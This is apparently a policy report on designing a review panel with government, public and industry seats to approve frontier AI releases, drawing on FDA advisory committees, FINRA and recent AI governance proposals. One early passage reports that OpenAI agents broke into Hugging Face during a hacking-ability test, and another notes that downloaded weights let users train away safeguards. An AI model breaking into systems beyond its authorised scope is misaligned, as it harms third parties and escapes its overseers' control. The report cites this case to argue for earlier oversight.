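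Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, needs stricter treatment. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and train away its safeguards. A panel can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Open weights also have benefits, because outside researchers can inspect the model and small firms can build on it cheaply. A fair review would test the model with the changes its users could make. *Certified Safe* applies this principle to every release and says testers should try the methods users will have in the planned setting, including further training where users could do that.

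Developers object most strongly to review of internal use because their staff constantly experiment with new models, and waiting for approval would slow research. Verma and colleagues left development free of approval for this reason. But a model can do harm or be worth stealing before any customer sees it. Review of internal use is also difficult to enforce. *Certified Safe* rates secret internal use among the hardest problems for any approval scheme and recommends protecting whistleblowers. It cites Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which came out in 2015 when an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators.

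Even a rule that covers internal use may apply too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was still testing and had not yet faced a decision about deployment, so a panel that acted only at release would have had nothing to review, however strong its powers.

To address that kind of risk, a panel would need a say before training or testing begins. *Certified Safe* proposes that a developer apply for permission to train a model. The developer would have to describe the model, predict its abilities at several points during training, and show that its safety measures and security were adequate. If the model turned out far more capable than predicted, the board could pause training. Belfield compared such permission to the approval governments already require for rocket launches and some dangerous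 biological experiments.

Adding approval at the earlier stage would be a considerable burden, because the panel would have to judge a model that does not yet exist and meet much more often. In a lighter version, the panel would set general conditions for risky tests, such as how to isolate them from the internet, and inspectors would enforce those conditions. *Certified Safe* accepts that a government might begin with approval at release and add the earlier stage later.

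### What the panel may decide

A panel that can only approve or refuse may approve a useful model with one serious weakness, despite its doubts, because refusal seems out of proportion. De Mooy proposed five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, and restriction under a named legal power. Each would come with written reasons based on published standards.

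A panel can attach conditions to its approval that deal directly with a model's weakness. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer whose model fails a requirement can change the model or narrow its release plans. If a model gave too much help with dangerous biology, for example, the company might retrain it or offer it only without access to those functions. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so companies may prefer to narrow the release.

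Conditions have two disadvantages. Somebody must check that the company keeps them, and it is uncertain how well inspectors could detect that a developer had quietly weakened a safeguard. Large developers could also support costly conditions to keep out smaller competitors, as in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory.

A request for more evidence is the easiest outcome for a divided panel to agree on, so it needs limits. The panel should have to name the missing evidence and explain what result would satisfy it. Otherwise it could block a model indefinitely without formally rejecting it.

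### Deadlines, appeals and changed models

If the panel misses its deadline, the model can be either released or withheld by default. De Mooy favoured release, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. A developer would then know the longest delay it could face, and officials could not block a product by doing nothing.

American drug law once had a similar rule. In 1937, a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. According to *Certified Safe*, the law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to block a drug. If the agency did not object in time, the company could sell it. Around 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market largely by repeatedly finding the application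 incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold.

Automatic release is riskier still on a tripartite panel, because members who favour a developer could secure release without winning a vote, by delaying it until time ran out. Under automatic refusal, members who oppose the developer could block release in the same way. A compromise is to pass an undecided case to a named official, who must decide within a short further period and publish the reasons. The deadline should also be paused while the panel waits for evidence from the developer, so that the developer does not benefit from sending it late.

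De Mooy argued that a developer should receive a written explanation of a restriction, with only narrow redactions for national security, and a stated way to get it lifted. The developer could then appeal to a different government authority. She noted that companies already have such rights in pharmaceuticals, aviation and export control.

Appeals against the panel's decisions could go to a court, a minister or a small technical tribunal. A court is independent but slow, and judges are better at checking whether a panel followed its procedure than whether a model is safe. A minister can decide quickly and answers to voters, but is easier to lobby. If the minister can substitute a different decision, the panel's decision is no longer binding in practice. A technical tribunal avoids some of these problems, but it would compete with the panel for the same few experts.

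The panel's designers must also decide who may appeal. If only developers can appeal, the panel will have more reason to fear refusing a model than approving one. Letting public members appeal an approval would correct that and give them something close to the right to sue that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public groups.

Finally, developers change models after approval by retraining them, connecting them to new tools and lengthening the time they can work alone. Sending every change back to the panel would overwhelm it and could delay urgent safety repairs. If developers decided which changes to send back, a company could win approval for a cautious model and then gradually replace it with a riskier one.

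*Certified Safe* proposes that the developer notify the regulator when it plans to retrain a model to fix a safety problem. The model would stay in use while the regulator repeated a sample of the tests. The approval would not need regular renewal, but the developer and the regulator would retest the model from time to time with the latest techniques. Retesting matters because better software around a model can make it more capable even if its weights don't change. A panel should review a model again when its measured abilities rise sharply, when the company wants to deploy it in a new setting, or after a serious incident.

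### How the FDA's advisory committees work

The FDA, which regulates drugs in the United States, has long used review panels that only give advice. It has more than 30 advisory committees and can ask one to review the evidence on a drug or device, usually in public. The members usually vote on whether to recommend approval, and the FDA then makes the final decision.

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the two committees that review opioid painkillers. Each has 11 core voting members. Most are specialists, and one represents consumers. Each committee may also have one nonvoting industry representative. According to MedTech Dive, that member is meant to speak for the industry as a whole, not their employer.

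The voting members must disclose their financial interests, and the FDA can exclude them from a meeting or grant a waiver. In 17 opioid meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, GAO counted 15 recusals out of 496 invitations. The industry member is exempt from these conflict-of-interest rules because the seat exists to represent an interest.

These committees are a useful but partial comparison for an AI panel. The consumer member has one vote among 11 or more, and industry representatives can speak but not vote. Government officials have no vote either, but the FDA appoints the members, can add temporary ones, writes the questions and decides whether to hold a meeting.

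In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. The FDA said this would reduce perceived industry influence. The change probably had little effect, because the industry members could not vote. A 1997 law also protects at least some of their seats. pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* reported that the law requires an industry member on every panel. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*, Genevieve Kanter, a public policy professor at the University of Southern California, said people have read it as covering only committees created since 1997. For an AI panel, this suggests that the law should clearly specify seats for all three sides, because an agency head who can remove industry members can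 presumably remove public members too.

### How often the FDA follows the advice

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) draws on the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. The agency's later action agreed with the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases where the two could be compared, or 88 percent. Earlier studies of other periods found agreement of 78 and 72 percent.

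The total does not show the difference between favourable and unfavourable votes. The table shows what happened to new drugs. Its last column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug.

| Committee's vote | FDA approved within a year | FDA approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

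So a third of the drugs that a committee voted against eventually reached the market without a second vote. The overall agreement rate is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because committees favoured approval in 147 of these 207 final votes. An agency that ignored its advisers and approved everything would still have agreed with them 71 percent of the time. The first column gives better evidence, since approval within a year was about seven times as common after a favourable vote as after an unfavourable one.

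Even that does not prove the votes changed decisions. Daval and colleagues offered three explanations: the committees may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may arrange the meetings to get the answer it wants.

Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Some approvals after an unfavourable vote may therefore have been a response to new evidence rather than defiance of the advisers, though the agency usually did not ask the committee to review that evidence. Advisers voted to wait for trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results came.

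A drug can still sell well after a 700-day delay, but a frontier model would probably be obsolete by then, so an unfavourable opinion that delayed release for that long would amount to a refusal. However, a developer can often retrain and retest a model in weeks, so a panel that rejected a model could review the improved version soon afterwards, provided the rules required it to go back to the panel.

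### The aducanumab case

The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. One large trial appeared to succeed and another failed. In November 2020, the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, and the FDA considered this reasonably likely to help them. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study of the 409 meetings, so he had a personal history with its subject, although the study's counts come from public records.

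Daval and colleagues described the affair as a sign of how much an agency's reputation can suffer when it overrules its advisers without adequate justification. The damage was real, but the FDA was able to withstand it. The case shows the risk of purely advisory panels, especially when the agency can switch to a new argument after the vote. A simple safeguard would be to require the agency to return to the panel whenever it wants to rely on grounds or evidence the panel has not considered.

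### The committees in 2026

The FDA has also been asking its committees for advice less often. The share of approved drugs that it referred to a committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interpreted the pattern as a strategy of using committees to gain legitimacy and avoiding them before controversial reversals. That may be right, but the counts alone cannot establish a motive, and the decline could also reflect the work of preparing meetings and the disruption of the pandemic.

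The decline became sharper in 2025, when the FDA held 14 advisory meetings, down from 38 in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven, perhaps because it left out some kinds of meeting. In three of those seven cases, the FDA went against the committee, approving two drugs after negative votes and rejecting one after a positive vote, according to McKenzie (2026), *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The disagreement rate was 43 percent, compared with 16 percent from 2020 to 2024, but seven cases are too few to show a trend.

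FDA advisory committees resumed meeting in the spring of 2026 after a nine-month gap. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* linked the gap partly to turnover among the agency's leaders. In September, a device panel voted in favour of Galleri, a blood test that screens for many cancers at once, although BioWorld reported that concerns remained.

Some officials have defended holding fewer votes on individual products. George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's top drug regulator, told KFF Health News that committees would be more useful if they studied questions that affect many companies, such as how to measure whether a drug for muscular dystrophy works (*Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). This is reasonable, and an AI panel could also advise on which tests to use. But the public would not have learned from general advice that ten experts thought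 the evidence for aducanumab was inadequate. Richard Pazdur, who left the agency in December 2025, argued that public meetings matter most when politics might influence a decision.

### Choosing between advice and binding power

An advisory panel leaves the decision with officials who answer to an elected government and may know classified facts that the panel does not. There is also less reason to try to capture the panel, since the agency can still reject its advice. A binding panel prevents a minister or agency head from overruling its members under pressure to approve a popular product or block an unpopular company. But a mistaken decision is then harder to correct, and the industry has more to gain from influencing each seat.

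The FDA's record supports a middle course in which the agency could overrule the panel, but only within a fixed period and with published reasons. The model would stay unreleased in the meantime. A stronger version would make the panel's refusals binding and leave its approvals as advice. The final figures for new drugs give some reason to treat the two differently, since the FDA approved 20 drugs against a committee's advice and withheld only five that a committee had supported. Developers would object, with some justification, that this favours caution, because either the panel or the agency could block a release.

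In either version, the law should require the agency to send the panel every model that meets the trigger. The FDA's advisers lost most of their say over new drugs because the agency stopped consulting them, and a panel with binding power could lose its influence the same way.

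## Choosing the panel's legal form and funding

A panel's legal form determines who can appoint and dismiss its members, who pays for its work, and whether a court would uphold its refusals. The table compares four forms that people have proposed or tried for frontier AI.

| | Who appoints the members | Who pays | Who can overrule it | Force of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel inside a government agency | The president or the head of a department | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | The courts, and the agency head if the panel is advisory | Binding if Congress makes it so |
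| Self-regulatory organisation under an agency | Member companies elect some, and the board chooses others | Member companies | The supervising agency, then the courts | Binding on members, subject to the agency's review |
| Purely private standards body | The founding companies | The founding companies | No outside authority | Whatever the companies have agreed to |
| Private verifiers with a state licence | Each verifier's owners | The developers that hire them | The state can withdraw a licence | None, unless a law attaches consequences |

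None of these forms guarantees a tripartite panel. Congress could require an agency or a self-regulatory organisation to have government, public and industry seats. In a private standards body, the founders would have to create these seats voluntarily and could later remove them. Verifiers are usually separate organisations with their own clients, so a tripartite panel would fit better as their overseer, deciding which verifiers to license and how to act on their findings.

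### A panel inside a government agency

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the FAA that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. This is the simplest legal form because the government would be using its own power.

Choosing public and industry members is harder. The Constitution's Appointments Clause allows only the president, the courts or the heads of departments to appoint officials who exercise significant federal power. An industry association or a coalition of consumer groups could nominate members for a binding panel, but the government would have to appoint them. Congress has more freedom to decide who appoints the members of a panel that only gives advice.

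Rasser's proposal for a security review agency, made after the Fable 5 shutdown, is more detailed. CAISI would provide the technical expertise, and the agency's leaders would have fixed terms and a protected budget. The agency would review a model for up to 30 days before release, and outside evaluators would check the results. If there were a credible and acute threat, the agency could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and issue a temporary order, which it would have to justify in writing within 30 days.

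Rasser put the burden of proof on the government, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. These rules are sensible for a model people already use, since a mistaken order interrupts their work. They suit a new model less well, because a developer could gain by withholding evidence.

He also pointed out that Congress would have to create both a body that can test models and the legal power to act on the results, which CAISI lacks.

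*Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), describes two drawbacks of direct regulation. Developers release new models every few months, while an agency like the FDA can take years to decide. Control over releases would also give the White House a way to interfere for reasons other than safety.

Money and staff are more immediate problems. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wanted Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Chris Fall, who became CAISI's director after Burns lost the post, resigned in July after about three months. An agency with so little money and such unstable leadership would struggle to support a panel, even one with strong legal powers.

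### How FINRA works

Most of the 2026 proposals for a self-regulatory organisation copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, licenses brokers, and can fine, suspend or expel violators. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so an expelled firm usually has to close.

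The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, the private body that handles everyday regulation. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also amend the rules itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

FINRA's member firms fund it through fees that depend partly on their revenue, the number of brokers they employ and how much they trade. A firm cannot avoid these fees by moving to a more lenient regulator, because no other organisation does the same job.

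FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms, with up to 150 registered staff, elect three, firms with 151 to 499 elect one, and firms with 500 or more elect three. Small firms have as many elected seats as the largest firms, which employ far more brokers. The remaining industry governors come from particular kinds of business.

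The board itself appoints the public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to the industry but don't have to represent investors. The public majority can therefore include retired officials, professors and executives from other fields. A tripartite AI panel that copied this rule would also have to require some of its public members to represent the people affected.

Critics say FINRA is lenient despite this majority. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect, according to Kahn. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply with the rules.

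FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but did not use it in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some commercial interest in finding fault, but it worked from public records of complaints and disciplinary events. These criticisms suggest weak enforcement, but they don't establish that industry funding caused it, since government agencies also impose fines that large companies can easily afford.

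FINRA's job also differs from the one an AI panel would have. It mostly checks whether firms follow written rules, and it doesn't decide whether a stock is safe enough to sell. Its record is useful evidence about funding and supervision, but weak evidence of how well such a body would judge a new product.

### Hassabis's proposal and the White House version

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier models, citing FINRA as an example. The federal government would oversee the body, and industry would provide most of its funding. He wrote that it would need a lot of money to attract the best technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires.

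The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers could deploy a model in the United States only if it passed them. This requirement could apply to foreign models and open-weight models. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed serious enough.

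Hassabis expected developers to help design the early tests. Later, the body would build its own tests and keep them secret, so developers could not train a model specifically to pass them.

Hassabis's essay says the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, but it doesn't give the number of seats or mention government or public members. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he told reporters he wanted a majority of independent members, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He also hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026.

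The version Hassabis described to Axios is closer to a tripartite panel, but it still has no members representing the public. A prize-winning computer scientist may be independent of Google and still have no mandate from the people a model could harm. Hassabis wrote that technologists alone should not settle the wider economic and philosophical questions about AI, but he left those questions outside the body's work.

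He also didn't explain who would decide when the tests were good enough to become mandatory. If the board made that decision, developers would have a reason to keep finding faults in the tests. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the safety organisation LawZero, told reporters that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making reviews mandatory. The simplest plan would be to set a date in the law, which Congress could postpone if the tests proved inadequate.

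The proposal attracted unusually wide support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation.

Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for an AI standards body under the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Kahn wrote that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, but at least one other agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, supervises a similar body for futures trading. The SEC's authority concerns securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before it could supervise reviews of AI models.

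### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House plan stalled, and the companies went ahead without it. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with other developers on a common body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December 2026, no reports have confirmed a launch.

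Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. According to 李's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a new regulator, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

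The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. It would also specify what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the job, but a second tester might duplicate its work.

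The organisation's enforcement powers are also unclear. A developer that disliked a finding could presumably leave and release its model anyway, unless it had signed a contract preventing this. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be among the first companies covered, so a strict standard could put the founders at a disadvantage to outside competitors.

The working group discussed several former officials as possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on the list. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, has ties to both the government and a developer because he advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

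A private body can start quickly, and it could try out tests before a legislature makes them compulsory. The September accord also gives it some political support, because the signers promised to meet regularly to establish standards, according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. But such meetings between competitors raise antitrust questions, and the public side would depend entirely on the goodwill of the founders, who could decide who joins, what members see and whether anyone has to listen to the members.

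### California's licensed verifiers

California took a different route on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) deals with independent verification organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

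An independent verification organisation is a body the state designates for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods to measure them. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to take the required steps for selecting and regulating these organisations. It must convene working groups to hear from interested parties about standards, then report their findings to the legislature. Each designated organisation must report every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes until its deadline, those annual reports will not begin before 2029.

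The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary framework, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. A developer can therefore release a model without hiring a verifier, and a critical assessment does not by itself block a release. The public has some chance to influence the standards through the working groups but cannot vote on individual models.

An early draft would have required courts in injury lawsuits to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant showed otherwise. The legislature dropped that provision. Developers therefore have less reason to seek certification, but injured people don't have to overcome a presumption based on the work of a verifier the developer paid.

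Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton noted that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before each release whether to block the model. A dangerous model might therefore reach the public if the verifier thought the risk was serious but not imminent.

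Private verifiers might work faster than an agency, and competition could encourage them to improve their methods. But they would find it harder to get classified information. They would also depend on their clients for income, which is the main objection to this form.

### Industry money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid credit-rating agencies to judge how risky the securities were. A bank could switch to another agency if it expected a better rating there. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later failed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy called this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

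The comparison fits private verifiers better than FINRA. A developer that can choose its verifier can threaten to hire a more lenient one next time, whereas a brokerage firm can't replace FINRA with a more lenient regulator. Who selects the reviewer therefore seems to matter at least as much as who pays. California could reduce the problem by having a state official assign a verifier to each developer. The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law left the idea to an SEC study, and the SEC never put it into practice.

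A single reviewer can still depend too much on its funders if it has only a few. Suppose five developers voluntarily split an annual budget of $100 million equally. If one leaves, the reviewer loses $20 million, a fifth of its income, and may have to dismiss some testers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and the law prevents most of them from leaving while they stay in business. An AI reviewer could get similar protection from a compulsory levy that developers pay whether or not their models pass.

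A panel inside a government agency could still be influenced by the companies it reviews. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates goals with the industry, including how quickly it will review applications. If an AI panel had the same arrangement, AI companies would help set the deadlines for reviewing their own systems.

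Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed separate structures and finances for writing the standards, building the testing tools and evaluating the models. AI companies would not fund the standards, which define what counts as "safe" or "tested". They would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that already runs AI benchmarks.

Taxpayers or charities could probably afford to fund the standards alone, since writing them mainly requires people. Testing large models requires expensive computing power, so it makes financial sense for developers to pay for the testing tools. But they may then put less money into tests they expect to fail, and a strict standard has little effect when nobody can measure whether a model meets it. The people who write the standards should therefore be able to require new tests at the developers' expense.

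A tripartite panel would also exercise judgement that no written standard can replace, particularly in its first years, so its members' pay and technical advisers should come from the same neutral source as the standards. Government money is not perfectly neutral, because the government also buys AI systems, but it doesn't depend on whether a particular model is released this month.

The three also warned of "composition drift" on boards like FINRA's, in which the public representatives' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. Checking members' interests only at appointment would miss, for example, a professor who joins a panel with no ties to the industry but accepts research money from a developer two years later.

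### Giving public power to a private body

A private panel whose refusals bind developers would raise a constitutional question in the United States. Courts let private bodies help federal agencies as long as the agencies supervise them and make the final decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme in which a private company advises the Federal Communications Commission on how much money is needed and the commission decides.

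FINRA ran into this limit in a dispute with Alpine Securities, a small brokerage firm. It accused Alpine of violating an earlier order and tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure that would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the decision. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that this was unconstitutional. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine's time to seek review had run out.

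The court ruled this way mainly because expulsion could destroy the firm before any government official had looked at the case. The ruling was preliminary and did not stop FINRA's proceedings altogether, so most of FINRA's work continued. The Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute in 2025.

Refusing to approve a model is usually less drastic than closing a company. But frontier models become outdated so quickly that a developer would argue a long wait for the government's review amounted to a permanent ban. The risk would be greatest in the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, when failing a test would keep a model off the American market.

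Congress could avoid most of this risk by forbidding release until an agency approves the model, and by giving the agency perhaps ten days to accept or reject the panel's recommendation. Congress would then be imposing the wait, and a government official would be making the decision. The panel would formally be advisory, which makes it more important that the agency publish its reasons when it overrules the panel.

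As currently planned, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not face this problem, because its founders would submit to it by choice. That could change if the government later banned models that lacked the authority's approval. Companies outside the authority could then object that their competitors were exercising public power over them.

### Whom the president can dismiss

For about 90 years, Congress could protect the members of many federal commissions from dismissal without good cause. The U.S. Supreme Court ended most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional.

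The ruling probably extends to other commissions that can sue in federal court, issue binding rules or decide claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. A government panel that could block a model would almost certainly be in the same position. The fixed terms Rasser proposed would therefore not stop a president from dismissing the agency's leaders early. Protected funding and written findings would still help, since they don't depend on any one person keeping the job.

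The Supreme Court left room for protecting members of a body that "exercises no part of the executive power" from removal, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). A purely advisory panel might qualify. Congress may therefore have to choose between protecting the panel's members from removal and giving them binding power.

The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In a separate, narrow ruling, it found that the administration had not given a Fed governor a chance to argue her case before Trump fired her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. It would be risky to design an AI panel assuming that courts would protect its members in the same way.

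A self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA offers more protection, because its governors are not government officials and the president can't dismiss them directly. But he can probably now dismiss the SEC commissioners who supervise FINRA and could reverse its decisions. The protection also weakens if the government chooses too many of the private body's members. In 2015, the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government, although the law called it a private company, partly because the government appointed most of its board. If officials appointed both the government and the public members of an AI panel, a court might reach the same conclusion about the panel. Letting outside organisations appoint the public members would reduce that risk.

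If the panel sits inside an agency, Congress would need protections that still work after a president fires members. Trump's firings left the Federal Trade Commission with two members, both Republicans. A president could also fire an AI panel's public members and leave the remaining members to approve models. Congress could make approvals invalid while the public seats are empty, so that the firings would delay releases instead of helping them. But that rule would also let a president hostile to AI companies halt every release by leaving the seats empty, so Congress would have to decide which abuse concerns it more.

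## Dividing the seats and setting the voting rule

A panel with equal numbers of government, public and industry members can still favour one side. If three industry members on a panel of nine always vote together, they need only two more votes for a majority. Whether the division of seats is fair therefore depends on the voting rule and on what each side's members know and want.

### What each side brings and what biases it

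Industry members know how developers build and test models, what a condition would cost and whether a company could carry it out. They will usually want the panel to approve their own companies' models, but they may want it to refuse a competitor's.

Much of the evidence about such members comes from the National War Labor Board, which settled American labour disputes during the Second World War and had equal numbers of employer, union and neutral members. Chalmers and Derber (1950), in *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization During World War II*, collected the judgements of several former officials of the board. They found that employer and union members could often tell the neutral members whether a compromise would work in practice. Employer and union members also showed which issues mattered most to their side by how hard they argued, although a few argued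 equally hard about everything.

Government members can bring legal authority, classified intelligence and some accountability to voters. But the government is a customer of the companies under review. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A department that wants to use a model has a reason to approve it quickly. It might also want to keep a powerful model for itself, or use the review to pressure a supplier. According to TechCentral, the R Street Institute warned after the Fable 5 shutdown that the export-control order had become "a standing policy tool" against any developer that became inconvenient.

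The American government had a similar conflict of interest before it entered the war, when the War and Navy Departments tried to mediate labour disputes at their own contractors' factories while needing those factories to keep producing. As strikes became a more serious problem, the various agencies' mediators could not cope, and President Franklin Roosevelt created a separate board. Chalmers and Derber did not blame the conflict of interest for the mediators' difficulties, but keeping buyers out of the decision still seems wise. The government seats on an AI panel should go to agencies that test products or protect the public, not to those that buy AI systems. In the United States this would reduce the bias but not remove it, because the same president directs both kinds of agency.

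Public members can explain how a model might affect patients, workers or parents, and can object to a risk on behalf of the people who would bear it. But members from campaigning organisations may exaggerate the danger they campaign against and overlook others. Public members will also probably all come from one country, though the model may reach users everywhere. TechCentral pointed out that Hassabis's framework gives African governments no say in the body that would decide which models reach their markets. A panel can't seat every country, but it could take evidence from foreign regulators before it votes.

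### The American balance rule

The U.S. Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a government committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and of the work the committee has to do. The Act covers committees with at least one member from outside the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, so it would normally apply to a tripartite panel that advised an agency.

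How an agency satisfies the rule depends on who created the committee. If Congress or the president required the committee, the law or order can specify which interests have seats. If an agency sets up a committee by choice, it must submit a written plan for balancing the membership.

The rule's flexibility is useful for a government with hundreds of committees but gives the public side little protection. The rule sets no number of seats for any group, so each FDA committee can satisfy it with a single consumer member. An agency could also argue that two AI researchers with opposite opinions about risk provide balance, even if neither represents the people affected. A law creating an AI panel should therefore fix the number of seats and votes for each side.

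### The European Union's two bodies

The EU separates scientific experts from interest groups. On 1 June 2026, it appointed an Advisory Forum and a Scientific Panel to support enforcement of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members of both serve two-year terms.

The interest groups sit on the Advisory Forum. It has 174 members from industry, civil society and universities, whom the Commission selected from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. The EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three standards organisations. The members elect their co-chairs and adopt their own rules of procedure. They write opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states.

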